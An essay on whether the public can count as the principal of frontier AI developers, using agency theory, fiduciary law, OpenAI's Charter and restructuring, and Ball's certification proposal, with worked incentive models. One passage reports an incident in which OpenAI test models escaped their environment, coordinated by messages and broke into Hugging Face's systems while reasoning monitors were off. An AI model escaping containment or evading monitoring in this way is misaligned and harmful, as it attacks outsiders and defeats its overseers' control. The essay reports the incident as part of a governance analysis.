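# Whether Agency Theory Fits the Relation Between the Public and Private AI Developers

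## What a principal and an agent are

Agency theory studies what happens when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, to act for it. Patients rely on doctors, shareholders on managers and clients on lawyers, and in each pair the agent tends to know more than the principal and to want something slightly different. Economists built the modern theory from about 1970 onwards. Lawyers have had a narrower idea under the same name for much longer. Some writers now apply the theory to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On their view the public is the principal and these companies are its agents. Critics answer that the public never hired them. ("Agent" in this debate means a company or a person, not the software products sold as AI agents.)

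Before a developer releases a model, testers probe it for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping with biological weapons. OpenAI's testers had six months with GPT-4 but only days with o3, a later and stronger model, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, which relays a Financial Times report. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers also say they get days where they used to get weeks. Developers don't always hurry. In November 2026 Anthropic put off training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But suppose a company does cut testing to release sooner, and the model then helps somebody do damage. The disagreement is over whether the company failed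 people it was acting for, or was acting for its owners all along and harmed outsiders.

The first description is closer to what we say of a trustee who gambles with the trust's money. The second is the usual one for a factory that fouls a river. Economists call that damage an externality, a cost that falls on people outside a transaction and that its price does not include. The two descriptions support different complaints. A betrayed principal can demand an account of the agent's conduct, while an injured outsider normally asks for compensation or for a rule against doing it again. Whether the first description can apply depends on what "agent" means, and the literature offers at least three meanings.

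### Three definitions

The strictest definition comes from the common law, the body of law that judges in England, the United States and elsewhere have built up case by case. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a standard summary of the American rules, defines agency as a fiduciary relationship (explained below) to which both sides consent, and in which the agent acts for the principal and "subject to the principal's control". The consent can be informal or even implied, as Kleinberger (2011) explains in *Introductory Concepts in the Law of Agency*. Control is a stricter requirement. Under the Restatement, an agent must follow the principal's lawful instructions, and the principal can ordinarily withdraw the agent's authority even after promising not to. No member of the public can instruct OpenAI to test a model for another month, or dismiss it for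 refusing, so the public is not an AI company's principal in the legal sense.

Economists mostly start from *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976), which defines an agency relationship as a contract under which one or more people engage another to perform "some service on their behalf which involves delegating some decision making authority". This definition doesn't require loyalty. It treats the agent as self-interested, and the principal has to plan around that. It does require a contract, but Jensen and Meckling use the term broadly, to include implicit contracts and the continuing understanding between a manufacturer and a customer who expects the product to work. A paying user of ChatGPT has a contract with OpenAI in this sense, whether or not it delegates any decisions, but a person who has never used the product is much harder to fit into the definition.

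A page later, Jensen and Meckling say that agency costs arise in any cooperative effort, including writing their own paper, even without a clear principal and agent. That remark could be used to stretch the definition. But the paper is an awkward basis for a company's duties to the world, because it treats the firm as a legal fiction, a meeting point for contracts among individuals, and calls it "seriously misleading" to ask whether a firm has a social responsibility.

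The loosest definition comes from Arrow's *The Economics of Agency* (1984), an essay for the volume that opens with Pratt and Zeckhauser's *Principals and Agents* (1985). It requires only two individuals and an action that the agent chooses and that affects the welfare of both. In the simplest cases the principal also sets a rule for paying the agent. Because the definition requires neither consent nor a contract, a careless driver is the agent of the person whose car he hits, which Arrow grants "may seem an odd use of language", and society is the principal of a polluter whose conduct it cannot fully watch. An AI developer that skimps on testing is, by the same definition, an agent of the public.

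If whoever causes an injury is the agent of whoever suffers it, then failing a principal is the same as harming an outsider. Arrow's definition therefore counts the public as a principal only by removing the distinction that was in dispute. This is not a problem for Arrow's own purpose, which was to find situations that share the same mathematics. It becomes a problem when a writer establishes that the public is a principal in Arrow's sense and then claims things that follow only in the lawyer's sense, such as loyalty, obedience and the right to dismiss. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, uses both traditions to think about AI software and notes that the economic theory covers a wider range of situations than the common law does. Much of the argument about AI companies comes from people using different definitions, though people who share a definition can still disagree about whether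 the public has delegated anything.

### The basic model

The economists' version has a standard mathematical form, which Hart and Holmstrom (1986) set out in *The Theory of Contracts*. The agent chooses an effort level $e$, which costs him $c(e)$. Effort and luck together produce an outcome $x$, so that each effort level gives a probability density $f(x \mid e)$ over outcomes. The principal sees $x$ but not $e$, and can therefore tie pay only to the outcome, through a rule $w(x)$. Write $u$ for the value the agent puts on money and $v$ for the value the principal puts on it. The principal picks a pay rule, and the effort it is supposed to bring about, so as to maximise

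$$\int v\big(x - w(x)\big)\, f(x \mid e)\, dx$$

subject to two conditions. The participation constraint is

$$\int u\big(w(x)\big)\, f(x \mid e)\, dx - c(e) \;\ge\; \bar u,$$

where $\bar u$ is what the agent could get elsewhere. The incentive constraint is

$$\int u\big(w(x)\big)\, f(x \mid e)\, dx - c(e) \;\ge\; \int u\big(w(x)\big)\, f(x \mid e')\, dx - c(e') \quad \text{for every } e'.$$

The agent must be at least as well off taking the job as refusing it and, once in the job, at least as well off supplying the effort the principal wants as supplying any other level of effort.

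In an invented example, a manufacturer hires an outside tester to check a new pump. Careful testing gives the pump a 90% chance of surviving its first year, and careless testing gives it 60%. The tester values a payment of $w$ thousand dollars at $\sqrt{w}$ units of well-being, loses 3 units by being careful and none by being careless, and could get 9 units from other work. If the manufacturer could watch, it would pay a flat 144 for careful work, since $\sqrt{144} - 3 = 9$. If it cannot watch, a tester paid a flat 144 will be careless and keep all 12 units, so pay has to depend on whether the pump survives. Care raises the chance of success by 0.3, so the tester must be 10 units better off after a success than after a failure to make up for the 3 units lost by being careful. The cheapest scheme that does this and keeps the tester in the job pays 169 if the pump survives and 9 if it fails.

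That comes to 153 on average, 9 more than the manufacturer would pay for careful testing if it could see the work. The extra 9 compensates the tester for bearing a risk that serves only to motivate him. The manufacturer may also forgo careful testing because of the added cost. Careless testing costs 81, so careful testing costs 72 more when the manufacturer can't see the work, compared with 63 more when it can. If a surviving pump is worth between 210 and 240 more than a failed one, the manufacturer will settle for careless testing, even though careful testing would have been worth the cost if the manufacturer could see the work.

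For the general case with two effort levels, high (H) and low (L), and a principal who does not mind risk, Hart and Holmstrom derive the pay rule

$$\frac{1}{u'(w(x))} = \lambda + \mu\left[1 - \frac{f_L(x)}{f_H(x)}\right],$$

in which $\lambda$ and $\mu$ measure how tightly the participation and incentive constraints bind. The fraction is the interesting part. It compares how likely an outcome is under slack with how likely it is under hard work. A failed pump is four times as likely from the careless tester (0.4 against 0.1), which is why pay falls so steeply. It follows that any further signal about effort, beyond what the outcome already shows, is worth something to the principal. A log of the tests actually run would let the manufacturer rely less on luck. Hart and Holmstrom draw the general conclusion that agency relationships create a demand for monitoring.

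### What the principal cannot see

The tester's care is a hidden action, meaning conduct that the principal cannot observe. The older name for this problem is moral hazard, a term from insurance, where a policy against fire makes people less careful with fire. In cases of hidden information, the agent knows some fact that the principal does not. Arrow's examples include factories in a planned economy that hide their true capacity so that the planners will ask less of them, and buyers of life insurance who know better than the insurer how likely they are to die young. If everyone pays the same premium, people at higher risk buy more cover and people at lower risk buy less, which is called adverse selection.

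AI companies offer plausible cases of both hidden action and hidden information. Outsiders mostly cannot check whether a company runs safeguards on the models it uses internally, which makes this a hidden action. In Gioino (2026), *'We can't trust them completely'*, the research fellows Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who have written with senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, say that in many cases such safeguards "have not been deployed". A company has hidden information if it finds a dangerous ability in its own model and doesn't disclose it.

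In agency theory, a conflict of goals causes trouble only when the agent also has private information. LaCroix (2022), in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, quotes the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort, who say that if the agent has no private information, the principal can write a contract that controls the agent perfectly, even if the two want opposite things. If the pump manufacturer could see how the tester worked, it would pay 144 for careful work and nothing for careless work, and the tester would work carefully despite preferring an easy life. Conflict is still necessary, because secrets kept by an agent who shared the principal's aims would do no harm.

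This result assumes that there is a contract and that somebody will enforce it. Hart and Holmstrom acknowledge that models of this kind tend to take enforcement for granted. Once the press has reported that an AI company shortened its testing, the action is no longer hidden. Readers of those reports knew roughly what was happening but had no pay rule to change. To that extent, their problem was the lack of a contract, which more transparency would not have fixed. A government can supply something like a contract through fines or licences. Hart and Holmstrom list a regulator controlling firms as a less obvious case with the same formal structure, but in that case the regulator sets the terms.

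### Agency cost

Jensen and Meckling's lasting contribution was a way to measure the loss, which they call agency cost. It is the sum of what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on bonding, and the residual loss. Monitoring includes budget limits, operating rules and pay schemes as well as watching the agent, so the pump tester's extra 9 counts as monitoring. Bonding is money the agent spends to guarantee good behaviour, or to guarantee compensation for bad behaviour. The residual loss is the money the principal still loses, despite monitoring and bonding, because the agent's decisions differ from those that would have been best for the principal.

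Their main case is a manager who owns the firm. A sole owner who spends a dollar of the firm's money on a nicer office is a dollar poorer. After selling 5% of the shares he is only 95 cents poorer, and the nicer office starts to look like a bargain. As his stake shrinks, the temptation grows. (Jensen and Meckling suspect that perks are not even the worst of it, and that a manager with a small stake mainly stops bothering to look for new ventures.)

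Suppose a firm would be worth $10 million under a frugal sole owner, but buyers expect that once the founder has sold 40% of it, his spending will reduce its value to $9 million. They will pay $3.6 million for their 40%, not $4 million. The founder then has $3.6 million in cash and a stake worth $5.4 million, or $9 million in total, so he bears the whole fall in value. It is therefore in his own interest to accept an outside auditor if the auditor costs less than the discount. This argument works because the shareholders set their price before they hand over the money. It doesn't extend to people who bear the consequences of a company's choices without having bought anything from it, because they have no price to lower.

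### Fiduciary duty

The law deals with the same weakness differently, by imposing fiduciary duties. A person with power over someone else's interests owes that person a fiduciary duty, which is a duty of loyalty and care. Trustees owe this duty to beneficiaries, and agents owe it to principals. Company directors owe it too, but to whom depends on corporate law. The parties to an ordinary contract may look after their own interests as long as they keep to the terms, but a fiduciary may not. Under the Restatement, an agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the relationship. The agent may not take a side payment from a third party, use the principal's confidential information for the agent's own ends, or be the other party to a deal with the principal. The principal can waive these rules, but the waiver holds only if the agent has acted in good faith and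 disclosed every material fact.

Agency differs from contract most clearly in disclosure. A party to a contract who wants information should normally bargain for it, but an agent, as Kolt points out, must make reasonable efforts to volunteer facts that he knows the principal would want. For reasons like these, an overview on the University of Oxford's law faculty blog (2025) presents agency as a separate subject that cannot be reduced to contract.

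Some economists think the legal duty can achieve most of what pay schemes are meant to achieve in the standard model. Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber (2007) argue in *Agency Revisited* that the legal remedy for breach of duty can bring about the same efficient result as full information, with neither moral hazard nor adverse selection, because it gives agents a reason to be trustworthy and principals a reason to trust them. In practice, the remedy works only if the breach comes to light and someone has the right to sue over it. A client whose lawyer took a secret commission has that right. People hurt by an under-tested AI model may be able to sue over the injury, but to sue for disloyalty they would first have to show that the company had undertaken to act for them.

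## The case for treating the public as principal

Four arguments support treating the public as the principal of AI developers. They start from different facts and rely on different definitions of agency, so one can fail without undermining the others. The argument from dependence is the easiest to establish, but it supports the weakest conclusion.

### Dependence

Frontier developers decide how long to test a model, how well to guard it, and what to let it do inside the company before outsiders can use it. Those decisions affect people who cannot watch the companies make them, which satisfies Arrow's loose definition of an agency relation.

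In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a closed environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's retreat from nonprofit control, reconstructed the timeline. The AI agents had been passing messages to one another since 12 May. On 27 June OpenAI's responders connected suspicious activity to the test, but advised that stopping it "was not required". People outside the company could not object in June because they did not know about the activity.

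Part of this episode fits agency theory badly, because OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack and could not have disclosed this before then. But its choices about monitoring were hidden actions in the theory's usual sense. OpenAI later acknowledged that the tools it uses to check models' written reasoning for signs of trouble did not run on these tests.

The diagnosis matters most when disasters are rare. Suppose a careful developer has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster in any year and a careless one has a 1% chance. A year without a disaster is almost as likely from the careless developer (99%) as from the careful one (99.9%), so outsiders learn almost nothing about a developer's care from a clean record. Any incentive tied to results must therefore come from the penalty for a disaster. If care costs $100 million a year and lowers the risk by 0.9 percentage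 points, the penalty must exceed about $11 billion to motivate a developer interested only in money. For a disaster a hundred times rarer, the figure is $1.1 trillion, which hardly any company could pay. The alternative is to monitor care directly, through test logs, inspections and reports from staff, before anything goes wrong.

That is a good reason to want monitoring, but it doesn't show that a developer owes the public loyalty. A critic can accept the whole diagnosis and still call the risk an externality. Mitnick, one of the founders of agency theory, makes a related complaint about the economists' version in *Origin of the Theory of Agency*. He credits the economist Stephen Ross with identifying the key problem, but argues that Ross's analysis leaves out "the contexts that actually constitute the agency relationship" and keeps only their effects on incentives, contracts and risk. Treating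 the public as a principal in a stronger sense requires restoring some of that context.

### Grant

The public may have granted private AI developers some of their powers through the corporate form. The law gives shareholders limited liability, so courts do not normally make them cover debts that the company cannot pay. The law also gives the company legal personality, which lets it own property, sign contracts and sue in its own name. On this argument, people who use powers that the public has granted them should answer to the public for how they use them.

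The political scientist David Ciepley has worked out the fullest version of the idea. Jensen and Meckling describe a firm as a meeting point for private contracts. In *Beyond Public and Private*, Ciepley (2013) replies that private contracts could not produce a corporation, and that governments grant corporations their legal personality and their authority to govern themselves. Private contracts could not, for example, create full limited liability. Two investors can agree with a bank that it will never claim their houses if the business fails, but they cannot make that agreement with a stranger whom the business will injure next year. The stranger has signed nothing, so only the law can take away the stranger's claim on the houses.

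Ciepley therefore calls corporations "franchise governments". In a restaurant franchise, the chain supplies the name and the rules, while a local owner supplies the money and runs the kitchen. In Ciepley's version, the state supplies the legal powers, and private people finance and manage the business. The theory also weakens the claim of shareholders, the usual alternative to the public as principal. Ciepley points out in *Privatizing Sovereignty, Socializing Property* that in an economy of corporations, abstract legal entities rather than natural persons own most of the means of production. If shareholders own shares but not the company's assets, it is less obvious that directors work for shareholders alone.

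The obvious objection is that anyone can now incorporate. Legislatures once issued charters one at a time, to build a particular bridge or canal, so a canal company that dug no canal had failed at the task in its charter. Today a hairdresser and an AI developer can fill in much the same form, and the state doesn't assign either of them the task that an agent needs. If incorporation alone made a company the public's agent, every corporation would be one, and the theory would apply no differently to AI developers than to any other company.

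One reply is that a general grant can have a general purpose. Ciepley says that the main public benefit of corporations is long-term growth, and that treating them as purely private associations puts this benefit at risk. A franchisor can set hygiene rules for all its restaurants, and stricter ones for those that handle raw fish, without telling each restaurant what to cook. By the same reasoning, a state could attach conditions to incorporation for companies that could cause damage far exceeding their assets, since limited liability leaves the public to bear the excess.

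I think this reply succeeds in defending conditions and fails to establish agency.

Ciepley concludes that corporations belong in a separate category, neither public nor private, with rules of their own. That gives the state a reason to regulate them, but it doesn't oblige directors to serve the public first. The case for treating the public as principal needs something like Jensen and Meckling's definition, with the charter as the contract and the company's legal powers as the delegated authority. Even then, the service to be performed stays vague. The public that grants the charter is also narrower than the public affected, because OpenAI holds its charters from Delaware while people everywhere depend on its caution.

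OpenAI's history supports a better reply, because its original grant did name a task. Latsonas (2026) recounts in *The Punctilio of Humanity* that OpenAI's 2015 certificate of incorporation dedicated its property "irrevocably" to safe AI research and declared that the corporation was not organised for anyone's private gain. But OpenAI's founders chose that task themselves and Delaware accepted it, so here the company is bound mostly by its own promise.

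### Undertaking

OpenAI made its most explicit promise in its 2018 Charter. The Charter describes OpenAI's mission as making sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits everyone, and defines AGI as AI that works largely on its own and does most paid work better than people can. It then states, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." OpenAI also promises to stop competing with and start helping another project that comes close to AGI first, if that project shares its values and takes safety seriously. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

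The second promise may be the more telling. Directors of an ordinary company who gave up a market to a rival because the rival was careful would have to justify that to their shareholders. The pledge makes more sense if OpenAI is working for someone other than shareholders. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had said in a 2017 interview quoted by Latsonas that OpenAI wanted to be accountable only to "humanity as a whole".

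The Charter formally remains in place, and OpenAI's website still carried it in June 2026. In October 2025 the company turned its business into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of those affected and a stated public benefit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change on conditions. One condition in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is that the new corporation will publish the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". Not For Private Gain accordingly listed the Charter, including its stop-and-assist pledge, among the things that survived the restructuring.

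It is harder to tell whether the Charter still guides decisions. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April, lists democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The list contains no fiduciary duty to humanity and no pledge to stop and assist, though Altman foresees periods of collaboration with other AGI projects on serious safety problems. In June OpenAI (2026) said in its public policy agenda that the same five principles guide its work. By September Not For Private Gain was asking the company to confirm that it still meant the stop-and-assist pledge. Read strictly, the California agreement obliges OpenAI to publish the Charter, and it describes how the company will use the Charter only in a subordinate clause. A court might read that clause as a commitment, but OpenAI could argue that it is a description.

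Even if OpenAI's promise to act for humanity were in full force, it would not meet the common-law definition of agency, because humanity can neither accept OpenAI's offer nor give it instructions. Under trust law, a person can become a trustee by declaring that he holds property for others, even if they haven't agreed to it or don't know about it. A promise to act for humanity looks more like such a declaration, and its legal effect depends on the rules for charities and company directors.

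Latsonas doubts that such a broad duty can bind at all, and contrasts it with *Meinhard v. Salmon*, an American case about two business partners. Salmon took up a valuable new lease without telling Meinhard, and the court could say exactly how loyalty required him to act. He should have told Meinhard and let him share in the lease. Loyalty to humanity is harder to define, because some people would gain from a faster release of a medical model and others from another six months of testing, and the Charter doesn't rank their interests.

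The strongest answer to the problem of consent is the California agreement. The Attorney General signed it "on behalf of the People of the State of California", so an elected official has accepted some of OpenAI's promises for at least part of the public. The agreement also says that the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit owe fiduciary duties to its "public beneficiaries" under Delaware law. Neither side can end it alone. The agreement comes close to a contract in Jensen and Meckling's broad sense, but it lacks the control that the common law requires, because the Attorney General is entitled to notices, reports and meetings but cannot order the company to run another test.

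OpenAI also keeps considerable power over the wording of its commitments. Gioino (2026) reported in February that the company had removed all safety language from its mission statement when it restructured. In his fifth principle, adaptability, Altman expects further changes and promises to be open about them. OpenAI has also kept making new commitments. In September Altman told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic AI risk is acceptable, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*. In late November OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* gave human control as a reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These commitments may all be sincere, but an agent follows the principal's instructions, and here the company writes and revises the instructions. The formal mission is better protected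 than the Charter, since the nonprofit must give the Attorney General 21 days' notice before it agrees to change the mission in the new corporation's charter.

### Bargain

The fourth argument is that the public has no contract with AI developers but should have one. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy researcher Dean Ball sets out a detailed design in which the state would give developers legal protection in return for extra care.

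1. A legislature authorises a government commission to license private bodies that set standards for AI safety and security. The bodies must show technical and legal competence and independence from the industry.
2. A developer may apply to one of these bodies for certification, or stay out of the scheme altogether.
3. The body checks the developer against its published standards, with an audit once a year.
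4. A certified developer gets a safe harbour, meaning immunity, from tort claims (private lawsuits over injury or damage) that arise when other people misuse its models.
5. The immunity does not cover conduct that is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and the private body can withdraw it from a developer that breaks the standards.
6. The commission audits and relicenses the private bodies, and can revoke the licence of one that has been negligent, for instance by ignoring violations.

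Ball defends the trade by arguing that lawsuits are a poor way to govern misuse of a general technology. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company. Judges and juries without expertise would set the first standards for AI, in whatever order accidents happened. By Ball's account, only about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the American scheme for vaccine injuries.

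Because the scheme is voluntary, it has to satisfy the participation constraint. Let $L$ be what a developer expects to lose each year to claims over misuse, $s$ the share of that loss the safe harbour removes, $k$ the yearly cost of meeting the standards, and $r$ the commercial value of the certificate, which Ball expects to impress corporate customers. Staying out costs $L$. Joining costs $(1-s)L + k - r$. The developer joins if

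$$sL + r \;\ge\; k.$$

Suppose a developer expects $200 million a year in claims, the safe harbour removes 90% of them, compliance costs $120 million, and the certificate has no commercial value. Joining saves $180 million in claims, which leaves the developer $60 million better off. Now suppose the legislature weakens the immunity to a rebuttable presumption, under which courts assume that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the victim proves otherwise. If that removes only half of the expected claims, joining saves $100 million and costs $120 million, so the developer stays out. Ball concedes that some companies would quite possibly decline to take part if the protection were weaker.

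So the state can only get as much care from developers as they would take to avoid the threat of lawsuits. Ball thinks tort liability is a poor way to govern AI development, yet the plan depends on companies fearing it. If courts rarely hold developers responsible for misuse, $L$ is small and the state has little to offer. A legislature could raise $L$ by making the default rules harsher, though the choice would then feel less voluntary. Hidden information is also a problem because immunity is most valuable to a developer that privately expects its models to be easy to misuse. The standards have to exclude such a developer or make it improve.

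The incentive constraint is a separate test. Immunity gives a developer less reason to prevent misuse, just as insurance makes people less careful with fire, so the audits have to supply the missing incentive. In the example, suppose the developer could save $30 million by skimping on the standards, but would lose its certificate for the following year, at a cost of $60 million, if an auditor noticed. It will then skimp unless the chance of detection is at least one half. If the exclusion lasted three years, a chance of one in six would be enough. A yearly audit may or may not detect skimping that often.

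The auditors also need oversight. Ball foresees that many developers might choose the most lenient certifying body, and proposes that if the commission revokes a body's licence, every developer it has certified loses immunity. A company therefore has a reason to avoid a lax certifier whose other clients might cause a scandal. The penalty is so heavy that a commission might hesitate to use it. Ball calls it a blunt instrument and wants it kept for serious misconduct. Staffing is another weak point, because much of the expertise would come from the AI industry. Ball suggests divestment rules and a cap on the share of staff with an industry background.

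The public as a whole receives the extra care, but the burden of the bargain falls, oddly, on whoever is later hurt by misuse, because the state gives up their claims in exchange. Ball would consider limiting the immunity, for example to incidents with less than $500 million in property damage, which would return the largest claims to victims. The immunity never covers harm from a developer's own use of its models, and Ball gives the example of a model that escapes from its test environment and injures outsiders. That exclusion looks wise after the Hugging Face attack.

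If a legislature adopted the plan, the commission and the developer would fit the economists' definition fairly well, as Hart and Holmstrom's regulator and regulated firm do. The plan would create an offer, an acceptance, a reward and a way to withdraw the reward. The relation would still not meet the common-law definition, because a certified developer would keep working for its own profit and would owe the public compliance with standards, not loyalty. The proposal also suggests that the public has no such contract now, since nobody would need to create one that already existed.

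### What a principal could ask for

Whichever argument is used to treat the public as a principal, agency theory offers much the same remedies: monitoring, disclosure, bonds, rewards that depend on conduct, and the power to replace the agent. The public has partial versions of some of these.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that four outside research organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems from inside the company. Jensen and Meckling would call this bonding, since OpenAI, as the agent, is volunteering reassurance, whereas a principal's own monitoring would not depend on an invitation. The *OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment that critics published in October 2026, notes that OpenAI had urged California to write independent audits and shutdown controls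 into its AI safety law, SB 53, while the company's own reforms remained voluntary. California's Attorney General opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, and in October the Federal Trade Commission demanded safety documents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both inquiries concern past events, and neither gives the public a say while a company is deciding how long to test.

Disclosure has more legal force. The California agreement requires public reports on OpenAI's progress toward its mission at least once a year, and SB 53 exposes the company to penalties if it breaks its own published safety framework. But the company writes that framework. Not For Private Gain calls the version OpenAI published for this purpose in May 2026 a watered-down copy of its older Preparedness Framework, and points out that it mostly covers models released to outsiders. The coalition also found that OpenAI had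 not said publicly what it counts as a "safety and security" decision. The nonprofit's safety committee has the right to approve those decisions, so outsiders can't tell how far its authority extends.

Neither the California agreement nor Ball's plan requires a developer to post a bond. A bond would suit the problem of rare disasters because money set aside beforehand would still be available if the company became insolvent, so victims could recover some of what they would otherwise lose because of limited liability. OpenAI's nonprofit holds a stake in the business worth close to $200 billion. That stake would presumably lose value after a disaster, but so would every other investor's, and in the meantime the nonprofit gains when the company grows. Ball's safe harbour is the most developed of the conditional rewards, but it is still a proposal.

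The public most clearly lacks the power to replace the agent. The board of OpenAI's nonprofit can appoint and remove the directors of the for-profit company, and its safety committee can halt the release of a model. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had formally asked for delays twice, and Not For Private Gain reports that he met no pushback. But by October 2026, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, nine of the eleven people on the nonprofit's board also sat on the board they were supposed to oversee. The public elects none of them. Short of public ownership, its nearest substitute for the power to replace the agent is an attorney general willing to go to court.

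## The case that the public is a harmed third party, not a principal

Critics conclude from the public's lack of power to replace a developer that there was never an agency relation between them, whereas defenders of the public's claim see that lack as a gap somebody should fill. Critics compare the public to a neighbour whose house is hit by a builder's falling crane. She has a serious complaint even though the builder never worked for her.

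### Six conditions

An ordinary agency relation, such as a client's with a lawyer, starts when one party appoints the other and both consent. They agree on a task and usually a fee. The client can give instructions and end the arrangement. The public's relation to AI developers falls short on all six of these conditions, though some of the failures matter more than others.

Founders started OpenAI and Anthropic, and investors chose to back them. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's share prospectus, puts the money Anthropic has raised at $141 billion. The public appointed neither company. The common law can repair a missing appointment through ratification, in which a person adopts what someone has already done in her name and the actor then counts as having been her agent all along. OpenAI's promise to serve humanity might support a ratification argument.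 But ratification doesn't normally bind a person who was unaware of the material facts, and outsiders lack many of the material facts about a frontier model. The public also can't ratify the acts of a company that has only ever acted in its own name.

Agency theory assumes that both parties can decline the relationship, but the public cannot. In the formal model, the participation constraint protects the agent, who can refuse the job. The principal needs no such protection because it writes the contract and can choose not to offer one. With AI, the positions are nearly reversed. A developer could stay out of Ball's voluntary certification scheme, but a person who wants nothing to do with advanced AI still has to live with its consequences. Someone who cancels a ChatGPT subscription stops being a customer but remains as exposed to an accident as before.

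The task is unclear because members of the public want different things, which also makes loyalty to humanity hard to define. Shareholders disagree too, but they can still be a principal because company law has a voting procedure that turns their views into one decision. Citizens have elections, but they don't vote on questions such as how long a developer should test its models.

In law, an unpaid agent still owes duties to the principal, but in the economists' model the principal influences the agent mainly through the terms of payment. Customers pay AI developers for a service, and investors pay them in the hope of a return. The public pays developers nothing for the care they take to protect strangers, so it has no fee to reduce when they take too little care.

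A regulator can restrict what a company does without directing its work. A health inspector can close a restaurant, but the cook still works for the owner. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested giving the government authority to block training runs or releases. With that authority, the government could stop Anthropic from releasing a model but couldn't tell it to build a different one, as a principal could.

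Even Anthropic's shareholders may struggle to remove the people in charge. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that a special share will let the founders largely run the company indefinitely.

A defender might answer that the test is too strict. A child doesn't appoint her guardian, pay him or give him orders, and she can't dismiss him, yet he owes her loyalty. Fiduciary duties can therefore exist without agency in the ordinary sense. But this example helps the public less than it seems to, because a court or a parent's will appoints the guardian, and everyone knows which child he is responsible for. Developers would be in the same position only if some authority appointed them guardians of the public and said what loyalty required. Legislatures could do that, but their power to do so isn't evidence that the duty already exists.

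Joseph Heath's *The Uses and Abuses of Agency Theory* (2009) suggests a more modest use for the theory. Heath, a philosopher, offers a qualified defence of it against business ethicists who blame its popularity in business schools for corporate scandals. He recommends it as a "critical-diagnostic tool" for finding where firms and markets will break down if nobody shows moral restraint. On that reading, analysts can use the theory to identify unobserved safety testing as a weak point without settling whom the developer works for.

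### Harm without agency

The critics themselves describe a developer's carelessness as an externality, like a factory's pollution. In *The Corporation's Place in Society*, Rauterberg (2016) traces externalities to rights that are hard to enforce. A landowner can act against trespassers fairly easily, but she will struggle to enforce a right to clean air above her land, so the factory can pollute it without paying.

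Managers can still act wrongly under this diagnosis. According to Rauterberg's review, Heath's later book, *Morality, Competition, and the Firm*, accepts most of the usual case for managers serving shareholders. Heath argues that competition between profit-seeking firms generally benefits society, and that this benefit is the reason for letting managers pursue profit. Where a market fails, that reason no longer holds, and managers may use only those strategies that would be permissible under perfect competition. This rules out profiting from pollution or from customers' ignorance. Directors of an AI company could therefore serve their shareholders and still do wrong by cutting a test when doing so endangers strangers, because they would be breaking the terms on which society tolerates profit-seeking.

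Rauterberg finds the principle hard to dispute but considers the ethic built on it utopian, because the corporate marketplace effectively punishes any ethical conduct that reduces profits. If he is right, appealing to managers' consciences won't be enough, and someone will have to make carelessness more expensive for companies.

### Who pays for care

Suppose a disaster would cost outsiders $100 billion, and a developer can lower its probability from 10% to 4% by spending $2 billion on extra care. Expected harm would fall from $10 billion to $4 billion. This $6 billion reduction exceeds the $2 billion spent, so the extra care is worthwhile to society.

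If the public is the principal in the economists' sense, it must pay the developer enough to make the job worth taking, which is at least $2 billion for care that the public can verify. The public would pay up to $6 billion, so a deal is possible.

If the public can't verify care, the deal is no longer worth making for the public. Suppose it can see only whether a disaster has happened, and can't recover any money from the developer afterwards. It must then offer a bonus for each year without a disaster. Care raises the chance of earning the bonus by six percentage points, from 90% to 96%, so the bonus has to be about $33 billion to make up for the $2 billion the developer spends on care. A careful developer would collect the bonus 96% of the time, so the public would pay an average of $32 billion a year for a benefit worth $6 billion.

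If the public is instead an injured third party and the developer is liable for all the harm it causes, the developer can spend $2 billion on care and expect to pay $4 billion in damages, or skip the care and expect to pay $10 billion. Taking care costs it $6 billion in total rather than $10 billion, so it does so without anyone having to pay it.

The result changes again if the developer has only $20 billion to lose. Limited liability protects its shareholders from paying the rest.

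| What the developer can pay | Expected cost with care | Expected cost without care | Its choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full $100 billion | $2bn + 4% of $100bn = $6bn | 10% of $100bn = $10bn | Takes care |
| At most $20 billion | $2bn + 4% of $20bn = $2.8bn | 10% of $20bn = $2bn | Skips care |

If $D$ is the most the developer can pay, in billions of dollars, it takes care only if

$$2 + 0.04D \le 0.10D, \quad \text{that is,} \quad D \ge \frac{2}{0.06} \approx 33.$$

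A developer that can pay less than about $33 billion will skip care that is worth three times its cost. This figure matches the bonus because both must create the same financial gap for the developer between a year with a disaster and a year without one.

In this example, the same level of care is best under both framings, but a different party pays for it. Under the economists' version of agency, the public starts without a right to be safe and has to pay the developer to cooperate. If the developer is fully liable, the public starts with a right to compensation, and the developer pays for safety as a cost of doing business. Anyone who finds it perverse to pay a company not to endanger people has a reason to prefer full liability.

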